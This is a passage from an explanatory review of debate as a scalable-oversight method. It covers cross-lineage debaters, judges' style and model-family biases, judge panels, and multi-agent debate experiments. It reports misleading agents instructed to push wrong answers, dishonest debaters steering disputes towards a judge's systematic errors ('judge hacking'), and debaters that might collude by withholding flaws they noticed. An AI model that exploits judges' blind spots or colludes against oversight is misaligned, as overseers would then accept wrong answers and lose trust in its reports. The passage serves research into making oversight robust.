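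The two groups differed in how well the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic did this better than the judge did when the judge saw only the proposed answer. In the last two, the critic and judge were about equally good. Successful critics mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected good answers about as often as before.

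The judge's behaviour also mattered. In the successful pairings, the judge nearly always worked through the critic's claims itself. When the gpt-oss judge heard only from the proposer, it did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. When there was also a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and it summarised the disagreement instead of resolving it. Even a very capable second debater would be of little use to such a judge.

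A second debater of any lineage should at least be better than the unaided judge at telling the first model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A developer can test this before running any debates by having the candidate and the judge grade the same set of answers and comparing their macro-F1 scores. A candidate that only matches the judge adds no information on average, even if its mistakes are very different from the first model's. It might still help on particular kinds of question, but a single overall score would not show this.

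A weaker model can sometimes meet this minimum. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at finding them. It solved 60% to 74% of problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of answers. A model that solves fewer problems than its opponent could therefore still be a competent critic of the opponent's solutions.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. One model apparently played both proposer and critic in each pairing, so the experiment did not test a critic that spots the flaw but is much less persuasive than the proposer. The critic's opening statement produced all of the improvement, and later rounds made no measurable difference. This suggests that a developer with a weaker critic could end the debate after a single critique, so that a stronger proposer has no chance to talk the judge out of a sound objection.

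### When both debaters are far ahead of the judge

Matching the two debaters in strength does not close the gap between them and the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how that gap affects four games in which one model oversees another, including debate. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then gave every model separate Elo ratings as a debater and as a judge.

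On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. Engels and colleagues expected this because when both sides argue better, the improvements largely cancel out. Results were similar on two other question sets, and on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

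The cancellation depends on both debaters improving together. If a developer upgrades only Alice, nothing offsets her better arguments for a wrong answer, and the flat line that Engels and colleagues found may no longer hold. The same is true if training improves one model more than the other.

Engels and colleagues calculated that, even with equally strong debaters, debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the debaters were 400 points of general ability above the judge and the developer used the best number of intermediate models to bridge the gap. This was by far the highest figure for the four games, but it is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking answers at random.

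A better judge is therefore likely to help, but it also makes a suitable second debater harder to find. Under the condition Elasky and colleagues identified, an outside model that could usefully advise a weak judge may have nothing to add for a strong one. The models that can still help will tend to be the most capable, and Goel and colleagues found that the most capable models make the most similar mistakes.

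## How do style and model family sway the judge?

Two debaters of equal strength can write differently. One may write at greater length, sound more confident or use more headings, and a judge who likes that style will lean towards that debater whichever answer it defends. This is a bigger problem when the debaters come from different lineages, because copies of one model share the same habits and neither gains much from them. If the judge is also a model, it may lean towards a debater from its own family, either because the writing is familiar or because the two make the same mistakes.

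### What cancels between copies

A judge's consistent preference for one model's style affects a debate much like a difference in skill between the debaters. The preference cancels out when both debaters are copies of the same model. With different models, having the debaters swap sides cancels it out, though more questions stay undecided.

This works only if Alice writes the same way whichever answer she defends, and models may differ in how willingly they defend a false answer. Carro and colleagues made each debater follow one line of reasoning throughout, because they thought models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

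Suppose Bob hedges when he has to defend an answer he believes is false, while Alice never hedges. When two copies of Bob debate, hedging helps the judge spot the wrong answer. When Bob debates Alice, the judge gets this clue only if Bob has the wrong answer. If Bob is also a little more cautious than Alice when he is right, the judge may mistake his ordinary tone for doubt.

Using copies of the same model as both debaters does not cancel the judge's bias towards an answer. A false answer that sounds more familiar than the true one helps whoever defends it.

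### How much does style change a human verdict?

The best recent measurement comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. The researchers started with a neutral debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's later speeches by adding jargon, making the case longer, moving favourable information to the front or including logical fallacies. They rewrote the side with the right answer in some debates and the side with the wrong answer in others.

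Together, the rewrites moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Readers chose the first speaker 67% of the time when it had the rewritten speeches and 50% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point effect is about half the difference between these rates because it measures the shift from their midpoint.

The shift is worth about 60 Elo points. In the earlier example, the right answer was worth 100 points, so a debater who had it would win 64% of debates against an equally strong opponent. If the opponent had the favoured style, that would fall to 56%.

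The estimates for the separate styles were:

| Style | Shift towards the rewritten side | What changed besides wording |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | An additional supporting reason |
| Favourable information first | 9.2 points | The order of the information |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | Nothing intended |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | The reasoning |

None of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and the experiment found no evidence that they differ from each other. Only the jargon test cleanly isolates style by holding the content fixed, and its interval runs from −3.9 to 17.8 points.

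Two design choices probably make the effect larger than in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six models and kept a rewritten version only if it moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out any fallacy or padding the rewrite had introduced. However, they did not tailor the style to individual readers, and a persuasive model might learn to do that.

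Readers who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other readers. A warning might help, but only about 30% of readers identified the rewritten side. Readers also answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### How much does the advocate matter to a model judge?

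Liu and colleagues' study cannot provide a matching figure for model judges, because the researchers used its six models to select the debates. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured a broader effect, how far a verdict depends on which model wrote the argument.

One study used 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups each decided the same randomly assembled contests. Because the advocates were assigned sides at random, each would win about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered. But the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its contests against the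 weakest.

These gaps reflect both better legal points and better presentation. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis also gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have narrowed the gaps if weaker advocates had lost mainly because they overlooked good points. In each of the ten large judge set-ups, the average effect changed by less than 3 percentage points, and in some it grew. This suggests that presentation matters, although a weaker model may also make less use of the good points it is given.

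Whether two models came from different developers did not predict the size of the gap in their persuasiveness. The gap was usually largest between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI, and smallest between Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning showed the smallest gap between the strongest and weakest advocates, but a small gap doesn't always mean good judgement. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge may look hard to persuade because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones.

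### When both debaters expect to win

Confidence is one habit that might affect how a debater sounds. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each speech, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. They ran 60 debates between different models and 60 between copies in each of several versions:

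| | Different models | Copies | Copies told their chance was exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after the opening speech | 72.9% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| Average confidence after the closing speech | 83.3% | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| Debates in which both ended above 75% | 61.7% | 35.0% | 0% |

The prompts for debates between copies also told each debater that its opponent was equally capable, so the fall from 61.7% to 35.0% does not by itself show that facing a different model makes debaters overconfident.

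The timing suggests that the wording explains most of the difference. The gap between the two set-ups was already about 9 points when the models made their first estimates, before they had seen the opponent's case. Confidence then rose by similar amounts, 10.3 points against different models and 11.1 against copies. The 75% cut-off also makes the contrast look larger, because the copies' average final confidence was almost exactly 75%. Isolating the effect of lineage would have required the same instructions in both set-ups.

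In the experiment's debates between different models, average opening confidence ranged from 65.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.1% for a small DeepSeek model. If more confident models also write more assertively, a judge would see that difference in cross-lineage debates but mostly not in debates between copies of the same model. The experiment does not show that confidence sways judges, since the estimates were private and the researchers removed them before any judge read the debate.

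Overconfidence could also weaken the rule that lets a debater resign when it has nothing useful left to say, because a debater that overestimates its chances of winning has little reason to resign.

### A judge that shares a debater's mistakes

A model judge may favour a debater from its own model family because it favours that debater's writing style, as Kenton and colleagues suspected of their Gemini judges in 2024, because they share false beliefs, or both. Using two copies of the same model as debaters does not remove the bias from shared false beliefs, because the judge will still favour whichever copy defends a false belief it holds.

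Kim and colleagues tested the effect of shared mistakes by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This made models that shared the grader's errors look more accurate than they were, especially models from the grader's own company. Based on their Hugging Face match rates, a grader would accept about 40% of an unrelated model's answers to questions that both models get wrong, and 54% if the two models shared a company and architecture.

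Goel and colleagues had models grade free-form answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. Neither experiment included an opponent arguing against the wrong answer, so a debate might reduce the effect.

To see how this would matter in a debate, suppose Alice gets 100 questions wrong. Bob, from another lineage, has the right answer to 40 of them, and each debater defends its own answer. If the judge would have given Alice's wrong answer unaided, Bob persuades it 30% of the time. Otherwise, he persuades it 80% of the time. With invented figures for how often each judge shares Alice's mistake, the results are:

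| | Judge from Alice's family | Judge from a third lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which Bob is right | 40 | 40 |
| Judge shares Alice's mistake | 28 | 14 |
| Judge accepts Bob's answer despite sharing the mistake | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Judge accepts Bob's answer on the other questions | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| Alice's errors corrected | 18 | 25 |

The judge from Alice's family tends to reject Bob's answer on the questions where he has information that Alice lacks, so much of his contribution is lost. Overall accuracy could hide this, because the same judge probably has the same information as Alice and so does well when she is right and Bob is wrong.

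A judge from a third lineage corrects seven more errors in this example, but 15 of Bob's 40 right answers still lose. The other 60 errors remain under any judge because Bob is also wrong on those questions, so neither debater offers the right answer.

Researchers can separate a judge's family preference from a debater's skill by showing the same debates to judges from both families. If Claude wins 55% of its debates against Gemini before a Claude judge but 48% before a Gemini judge, skill cannot explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis gave every judge the same contests, which allows this comparison. The gap between Claude and Gemini is usually small, which is mild evidence against a very large family preference, but it describes the 20 judge set-ups as a whole.

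Some experiments use the same models as judges and debaters without this check. Prasad and Nguyen's six-judge panel had two instances each of three models, and two of those models also debated. The panel was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and gave 71.7% of all debates to the side opposing the motion, so the researchers did not rely on its verdicts.

### Human and model judges in the same experiment

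The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on the same kind of debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so a judge's preference for Claude could not favour one side.

The researchers analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions, but the main result comes from only one, in which one person answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, percentages consistent with a group of 92 people. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half held a false belief about the general topic.

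After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve, so the difference in gains somewhat overstates debate's advantage. Final accuracies differed by about 9 points.

The study also covered more than 75,000 decisions by model judges. When the researchers did not instruct the models to hold a particular belief, the results of single-judge debate included:

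| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5. Weak judgement is at least as plausible an explanation as their shared model family, since Gemma, a Google model, lost far more accuracy after debate.

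Debate had little to add for most of these judges because they already knew the answers. It had more to add in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the judges could not read the story. Carro and colleagues suggest debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

This matters when choosing a judge for cross-lineage debate. A model from a third lineage may not share Alice's false belief, in which case Bob only has to give it the correct information. If it does share the belief, Bob has to persuade it to drop the belief, and the model judges in this study did not reliably revise their beliefs in the right direction.

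### Errors that debaters can aim for

A debater can exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, whereas random ones favour neither side for long. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error in human supervision. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at the same institute, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge tends to get wrong.

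*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies this concern to debates that narrow a large dispute to smaller claims. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, so the judge has to be reliable on any claim a debater can steer towards, not just accurate on average.

Suppose a judge rules correctly on 95% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards any one of ten. If the judge's errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that it gets at least one of the ten wrong. A debater that knows which claim the judge would get wrong can steer the dispute there. An opponent from another lineage might notice this and object, but the objection only helps if the judge understands it.

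Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If each of seven jurors is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 13% of the time. But if a debater finds a subject on which a shared bias makes each juror wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 71%. This is why Voudouris argues that juries help only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

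### Do mixed panels of judges help?

Carro and colleagues tested this idea with panels of three and seven model judges. They instructed some judges in each panel to begin with a true belief about the topic and the others with a false one. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their judges also had different demographic personas.

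Reading the debate did not make diverse or uniform panels more accurate, but discussing it afterwards helped the diverse ones. With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The panels also differed in which judges changed their minds. In uniform panels of seven, judges in a correct minority gave up their belief 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a mistaken minority. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Diversity seems to have made it easier for a correct minority to hold out and for a mistaken one to give way.

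The study does not show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas caused this. The researchers also did not test voting in diverse panels, although voting avoids the pressure to conform that discussion creates. For human judges, combining individual verdicts by vote gave the best results. When the researchers weighted the votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it.

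Adding more judges is a poor substitute for choosing different ones. In a panel of *K* judges with an error rate of ε and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance in the share of wrong votes is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

If ρ is 0, using three judges cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.8, three judges still leave 87% of the single judge's variance, and seven leave 83%. *SLMJury* (2026) uses this relationship to explain its own results, though its small models checked whether answers were correct and did not judge debates. Its best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time and cost three times as much as the best single judge, which was right 89.55% of the time. Discussion among the judges never beat the strongest judge alone.

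A panel of three judges could include one from each debater's model family, so that their stylistic biases roughly offset each other. This would not remove mistakes that both families share, and each of these two judges might vote for the debater from its own family, leaving the decision to the third judge.

### Controlling style

Length limits are the easiest control. Khan and colleagues set one, as did Carro and colleagues, who allowed 100 words per turn. Both used the limit as a standard rule and did not measure its effect on style bias. A limit prevents one debater from writing ten times as much as the other, but a debater that uses the full 100 words may still have an advantage over one that stops at 60. Limits also disadvantage answers that take longer to explain. In a dispute over mathematics, for example, the honest debater may need a page to make its case when the liar needs only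 a sentence.

Prasad and Nguyen used a shared template that made every debater use the same headings and quote the exact claim it was answering. This takes little effort and removes some formatting differences between models. The templates did not stop private overconfidence, but telling models to also consider why the opponent might win reduced it, with confidence rising by only about 3 points over the debate. No one has yet tested whether judges would notice a change in tone.

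Hiding the debaters' identities is also easy, and it prevents a judge from favouring a famous name, but it does little about style. Suttle and Lillis's judges received only the facts, the legal issue and the two arguments, and the choice of advocate still made a large difference. A model judge may also identify its own family's writing style even when no name is attached.

A third model could rewrite both arguments in one style before the judge reads them. This would remove more of the difference in fluency and tone than a template can, and it could weaken a judge's preference for familiar prose. But it adds a model call for every turn, and the rewriter may drop the detail that exposes a lie or mistakenly "correct" a true claim. Letting each debater check the rewritten version of its own argument would catch some of these mistakes but require more model calls. The experiment by Liu and colleagues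 indirectly supports rewriting, because changing the presentation changed verdicts. A direct test would have judges read the same cross-lineage debates before and after rewriting, and check whether accuracy improves and the model preference shrinks.

Verified quotations give the judge something to rely on besides style. In their reading-comprehension debates, Khan and colleagues marked the quotations that matched the hidden story exactly. A simple program can do this if it has a trusted text, but it cannot determine whether a genuine quotation is relevant or misleading. Liu and colleagues found that readers who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better readers may have noticed the evidence more often, so this does not prove that directing every judge towards evidence would help.

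Studies of judged debates also commonly control for speaking order. Like Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues presented the arguments in both orders, which required a second judgement for each debate. A person who has already read one version cannot judge the other afresh, so studies with human judges need twice as many people.

The direction of the order effect seems to vary. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour the second speaker in turn-by-turn debates. Liu and colleagues' human readers were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Swapping the order within each story would have shown whether order caused the gap. It would not have removed a preference for one debater's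 style, because judges would still favour that debater in either position.

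## What do experiments that mix models in debate show?

Most experiments that mix models study cooperative debate. They can show whether a model corrects itself after reading a different model's answer, but not whether an opponent would expose a flaw or a judge would recognise it. Each model in a cooperative debate also acts as a judge by deciding what to believe, so the results may show as much about how models judge as about how they perform as opponents.

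No published experiment on judged debate seems to compare same-model pairs with cross-lineage pairs of equal skill. The judged debates described so far either used one model for both sides (Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues) or mixed models of unequal skill (Cao and Zhao, Jiang and colleagues).

### An honest newcomer and a misleading one

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for mixing models. The experiments used models from four families and three sets of mathematics and science problems. In each group, three agents answered a problem separately, then revised their answers four times, each time after reading the others' latest responses.

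The largest effect appeared with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on MATH-hard, a set of 262 difficult mathematics problems. The researchers compared three Llamas with a group in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them. In a third group, gpt-oss had instructions to commit to a plausible wrong answer. The results for the Llamas alone were:

| | Three Llamas | Two Llamas, honest gpt-oss | Two Llamas, misleading gpt-oss |
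|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed in the first revision | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Share of those changes that were harmful | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy before any discussion | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy at the end | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

A change counts as harmful if it ends in a wrong answer, even if the earlier answer was also wrong, which makes the 89% look worse than it is. Among the three Llamas, 11.0% of answers changed harmfully in the first revision and 1.3% changed to the right answer. If every harmful change had replaced a right answer, accuracy would have fallen by nearly 10 points, but it fell by only 2.3. Most of the harmful changes therefore seem to have replaced one wrong answer with another.

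The final accuracies are easier to interpret. Compared with the all-Llama group, the honest newcomer raised the Llamas' accuracy by 29 points and the misleading one lowered it by 20. The share of harmful changes doesn't reflect that drop because it was already so high in the all-Llama group that it could hardly rise.

This affects the advice a developer might take from the study. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how high the chance of a newcomer being misleading can be before adding one is no longer worthwhile. They divide the benefit of an honest newcomer by the sum of that benefit and the harm from a misleading one. When they measure benefit and harm by the share of harmful changes, they get 98% for the Llamas, which suggests that almost any newcomer is worth the risk. With final accuracy as the measure, the same formula gives about 59%. For a group of very small Llama models joined by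 a small Gemma model from Google, switching to final accuracy lowers the figure from 77% to 34%.

The researchers also tested whether a model from a different lineage protects a group that already has a misleading member. They told one of three Llamas to mislead, then looked at the problems that both honest Llamas had initially got right. On 30.8% of these, at least one honest Llama had a wrong answer by the end. When an honest gpt-oss replaced one of the honest Llamas, the corresponding figure was 6.1%.

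Part of this improvement may come from which agents the researchers counted. The honest agents in the mixed group were one Llama and gpt-oss itself, so if gpt-oss never gave up a right answer, it would lower the figure without protecting the Llama. If the two honest Llamas had abandoned right answers independently, each would have done so about 17% of the time to produce the 30.8%. Replacing one of them with a model that never wavers would then lower the figure to 17%, and only the further drop to 6% would come from protecting the other Llama. But two copies of the same model probably give way on many of the same problems, in which case protection would account for more of the drop.

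### Is the newcomer different or just stronger?

gpt-oss may have helped because it was much better at math. In the group with a misleading Llama, the two honest agents, gpt-oss and a Llama, averaged 76% accuracy after the first revision. gpt-oss was therefore right at least 76% of the time, unless the honest Llama had become the more accurate of the two. The Llamas started at about 44%, so one that copied gpt-oss would have improved a great deal. It might have gained as much from a stronger model in its own family.

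Nilayam and colleagues did not test an equally strong newcomer or a stronger one from the same family, but they found a smaller benefit when the regular members were stronger. Groups of three GPT-4.1 models started at about 76% accuracy on the same problems. Replacing one with gpt-oss cut the share of harmful changes by 15 points, compared with 54 points for the Llamas, and raised the others' final accuracy from 74.8% to 81.4%. We would expect this if the newcomer's advantage in skill mattered most, although stronger models also have fewer errors left to correct.

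The GPT-4.1 result is also weak evidence about lineage, because OpenAI developed both models. The study's test on science problems has the same limitation. In that test, an honest gpt-oss reduced the loss of initially correct answers from 7.3% to 2.6% in a group with a misleading GPT-4.1.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) examined skill and diversity together in smaller models. The researchers built 80 teams of three from 19 open models, and no team had two models from the same developer and generation. They sorted the models into three levels by how accurate each was alone. After debate, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% accuracy, teams of three middling models 87.0% and teams of three weak models 75.6%. Teams that covered more model families did no better once the researchers allowed for the members' strength.

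In the same study, mixing looked better when most of a team was wrong at first. Mixed teams then ended up with the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. A different model may have supplied something the copies all lacked. But many of the mixed teams also combined strong and weak models, so a strong model may simply have persuaded two weaker ones.

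### Better than which alternative?

The Llama models reached 71% accuracy with help from gpt-oss, but gpt-oss alone was probably more accurate. Adding gpt-oss would help a lot if a developer had only Llama models, but a developer who already had gpt-oss might gain nothing from adding them. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about mixing models just because they make different comparisons.

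Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed groups with the worst and best groups that used a single model. They drew the models from a pool with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and tested three kinds of debate. LLM Debate is the usual cooperative form. DMAD is also cooperative, but gives each agent a different method of reasoning. Div-MAD is adversarial and makes one agent challenge the other. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

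| Method and tasks | Worst single-model group | Mixed group | Best single-model group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| LLM Debate, text and images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Div-MAD, text and images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| DMAD, text and images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed groups beat the best single-model group once, tied once and lost four times, though two of the losses were by less than a point. The one win came from the adversarial method, the closest of the three to judged debate. That win is in doubt, however, because in the study's main results one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 49.5% with the same method on the same three datasets, almost the same as the mixed group's 49.6%.

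The mixed groups look better if the developer does not know which model is best. In every row, they scored much closer to the best single-model group than to the worst. The researchers could identify the best group after seeing the scores, but a developer facing new questions might choose badly. Mixing can protect against a poor choice, even if the models never detect one another's mistakes.

*SLMJury* compared debate with a harder baseline, the group's strongest member working alone. Three small models discussed for up to five rounds whether a student's solution was correct. The best debate between different architectures was right 84.52% of the time, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Debates between copies of one model also did worse than that model alone, but by only 0.7 to 0.8 points in the best cases.

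The larger loss may come from weaker members rather than from interference between different architectures, since a mixed group usually contains models weaker than its best one, whereas copies are equally strong. The models could also see the reference answer, so they had much less to argue about than opponents in a judged debate.

### Does the discussion add anything to the answers?

A group that debates also produces more answers than a single model, and extra answers can improve accuracy without any discussion. To control for this, Ferreira and colleagues compared each three-model team, which wrote nine answers over three rounds of debate, with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same models.

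The 80 teams did slightly better when their members voted than when they debated, averaging 89.4% against 88.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second sample of questions, the difference was 0.93 points. Teams of five agents drawn from four models did about as well with either method. Because both methods used the same models, these comparisons test whether discussion helps, not whether mixing models helps.

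Mixing models seemed to help when they voted. In 19 cases, a weak or middling team was at least 10 points more accurate after debate than its best member was alone. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. The different models evidently had useful answers, but the teams did not need debate to benefit from them.

Voting cannot fully replace judged debate, because two models that disagree will tie and a larger group can still share a mistake. But these results mean that the case for cross-lineage debate needs stronger evidence, since a judge might benefit just from seeing that another model gave a different answer. To show that the arguments help, researchers would have to compare judges who read the debate with judges who see only the two answers.

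They would also have to measure computing use carefully. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates between copies, the agents processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the voters did, because each agent had to reread the others' answers. Some long debates exceeded the space available to the models, which then returned empty answers that were counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced the amount by which debate appeared to trail sampling from 1.84 points to 0.06. In a cross-lineage debate, only the wordier model might run out of space, which could be mistaken for a lack of skill.

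### Why models give up right answers

Conformity can cancel the benefit of including a model with the right answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared majority votes before and after discussion in groups of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Prompts that promised a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem.

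However, the study's results do not suggest that mixing caused the harm. Accuracy fell after discussion in 15 of 21 comparisons with mixed groups and in 6 of 9 with groups of copies of the same model. The average change was −2.0 points for the mixed groups and −2.5 for the copies. The change in accuracy depended heavily on which models took part. On general knowledge questions, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while on school mathematics, a group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8%.

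Some models conform more than others. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, perhaps partly because many of the models were newer. Even when debate helps, voting can do better, because it also corrects mistakes but doesn't pressure models to abandon correct answers.

A smaller test by Nilayam and colleagues suggests that the quality of an argument may matter less than the fact that someone disagrees. They told one of three GPT-4.1 agents to give a wrong answer with four levels of support. On problems where both honest agents were initially right, at least one ended up wrong at these rates:

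| What the misleading agent wrote | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A bare answer | 7.5% |
| A confident assertion | 5.4% |
| A brief plausible reason | 5.8% |
| An elaborate false derivation | 10.0% |

There was no consistent trend, although each level covered only 100 problems. The errors were also easy to check, so the test provides little evidence about subtle deception.

Conformity should be less of a problem for debaters with assigned sides, because they cannot switch to the opponent's answer, though it could still matter if the rules let them concede. The judge also has no majority to follow, because each answer has one advocate. The gains and losses in cooperative debate therefore do not show whether cross-lineage debate would work before a judge.

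Li and colleagues examined 100 failed cooperative and adversarial debates by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions, and in 17, the right answer appeared but the method failed to select it. Judged debate might help, since a good opponent could challenge false assumptions and a good judge could recognize the right answer. But the researchers did not report these figures separately for mixed groups and copies of one model, so we cannot tell whether using different lineages makes either failure less common.

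### The missing experiment

To separate lineage from skill, researchers could take two models from different lineages, A and B, and have each criticise flawed arguments written by both. A judge would then decide whether to accept each argument. Suppose that the judge correctly rejects the flawed arguments at these invented rates:

| | A is the critic | B is the critic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrote the argument | 50% | 70% |
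| B wrote the argument | 56% | 60% |

The cross-lineage pairs average 63% and the same-model pairs 55%, so the difference in lineage adds 8 points. B is also the better critic overall, averaging 65% compared with A's 53%. If the researchers tested only A's arguments, replacing a copy of A with B would seem to add 20 points, but 12 of those would come from B's greater skill.

This calculation allows for small differences in skill, but a large gap could change how much lineage matters. The full experiment would therefore include pairs of equal and unequal skill, both within and across lineages. For a stronger opponent from A's lineage, researchers could use a larger model from the same family or let a copy of A choose the best of several drafts. They would use separate practice debates before the same judge to match its skill with that of a stronger opponent from B's lineage. If both opponents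 helped equally, the benefit would come from skill rather than lineage.

Some of the arguments should contain errors that researchers have planted, such as a false step in a proof, because they know exactly where those errors are. But A might easily spot a planted error, so other arguments should contain mistakes that A made on its own and that experts have located. The rest should be sound, to catch critics that object to everything.

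In a second part, the debaters would defend assigned answers, then swap sides, before a judge from a third lineage. Human judges would decide a sample of the same debates. Another group of judges would see both answers without the arguments, to test whether the debate matters. Same-model and cross-lineage pairs would have the same token budget.

Researchers should record more than the verdict. Before each speech, they could ask the debater to list privately every flaw it has noticed in its opponent's argument. If a flaw is missing from the list, the debater probably has a blind spot. If the flaw is on the list but not in the speech, the debater has withheld it, perhaps for tactical reasons or through collusion. If the debater raises the flaw and the judge still accepts the argument, a different opponent may not help. A deliberately colluding model might also leave the flaw off its private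 list, so this check would detect only some cases of collusion.

With rejection rates near 60%, researchers would need about 300 flawed arguments in each of the table's four cells, or 1,200 judged debates, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. Giving both critics the same arguments should reduce that number somewhat. The experiment would still cover only one pair of models at one level of skill. Another pair might share far more blind spots, so researchers would have to repeat the test with several pairs.

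## Can models of different lineages be trained against each other?

In the cross-lineage debates described so far, the researchers recorded the verdict and left both models unchanged. In debate training, which Irving and colleagues proposed, an algorithm adjusts the debaters' weights after each debate to make winning statements more likely, and repeats this over thousands of debates.

An opponent has to do more in training than in a single debate. In a single debate, Bob only has to know something useful about the answer at hand, which Elasky and colleagues found depends on whether he recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. During training, he also has to keep finding Alice's mistakes as she changes. Success is measured differently too. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*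 that a developer would typically deploy Alice without any debate, so what matters is whether her own answers improve.

No published study seems to have trained debaters from two lineages against each other in front of a judge. The main experiments on debate training used the same model for both debaters, so much of what follows about mixed pairs is inference.

### Three training arrangements

Suppose Alice answers a question, Bob criticises her answer, and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. The arrangement determines what the rewards then change.

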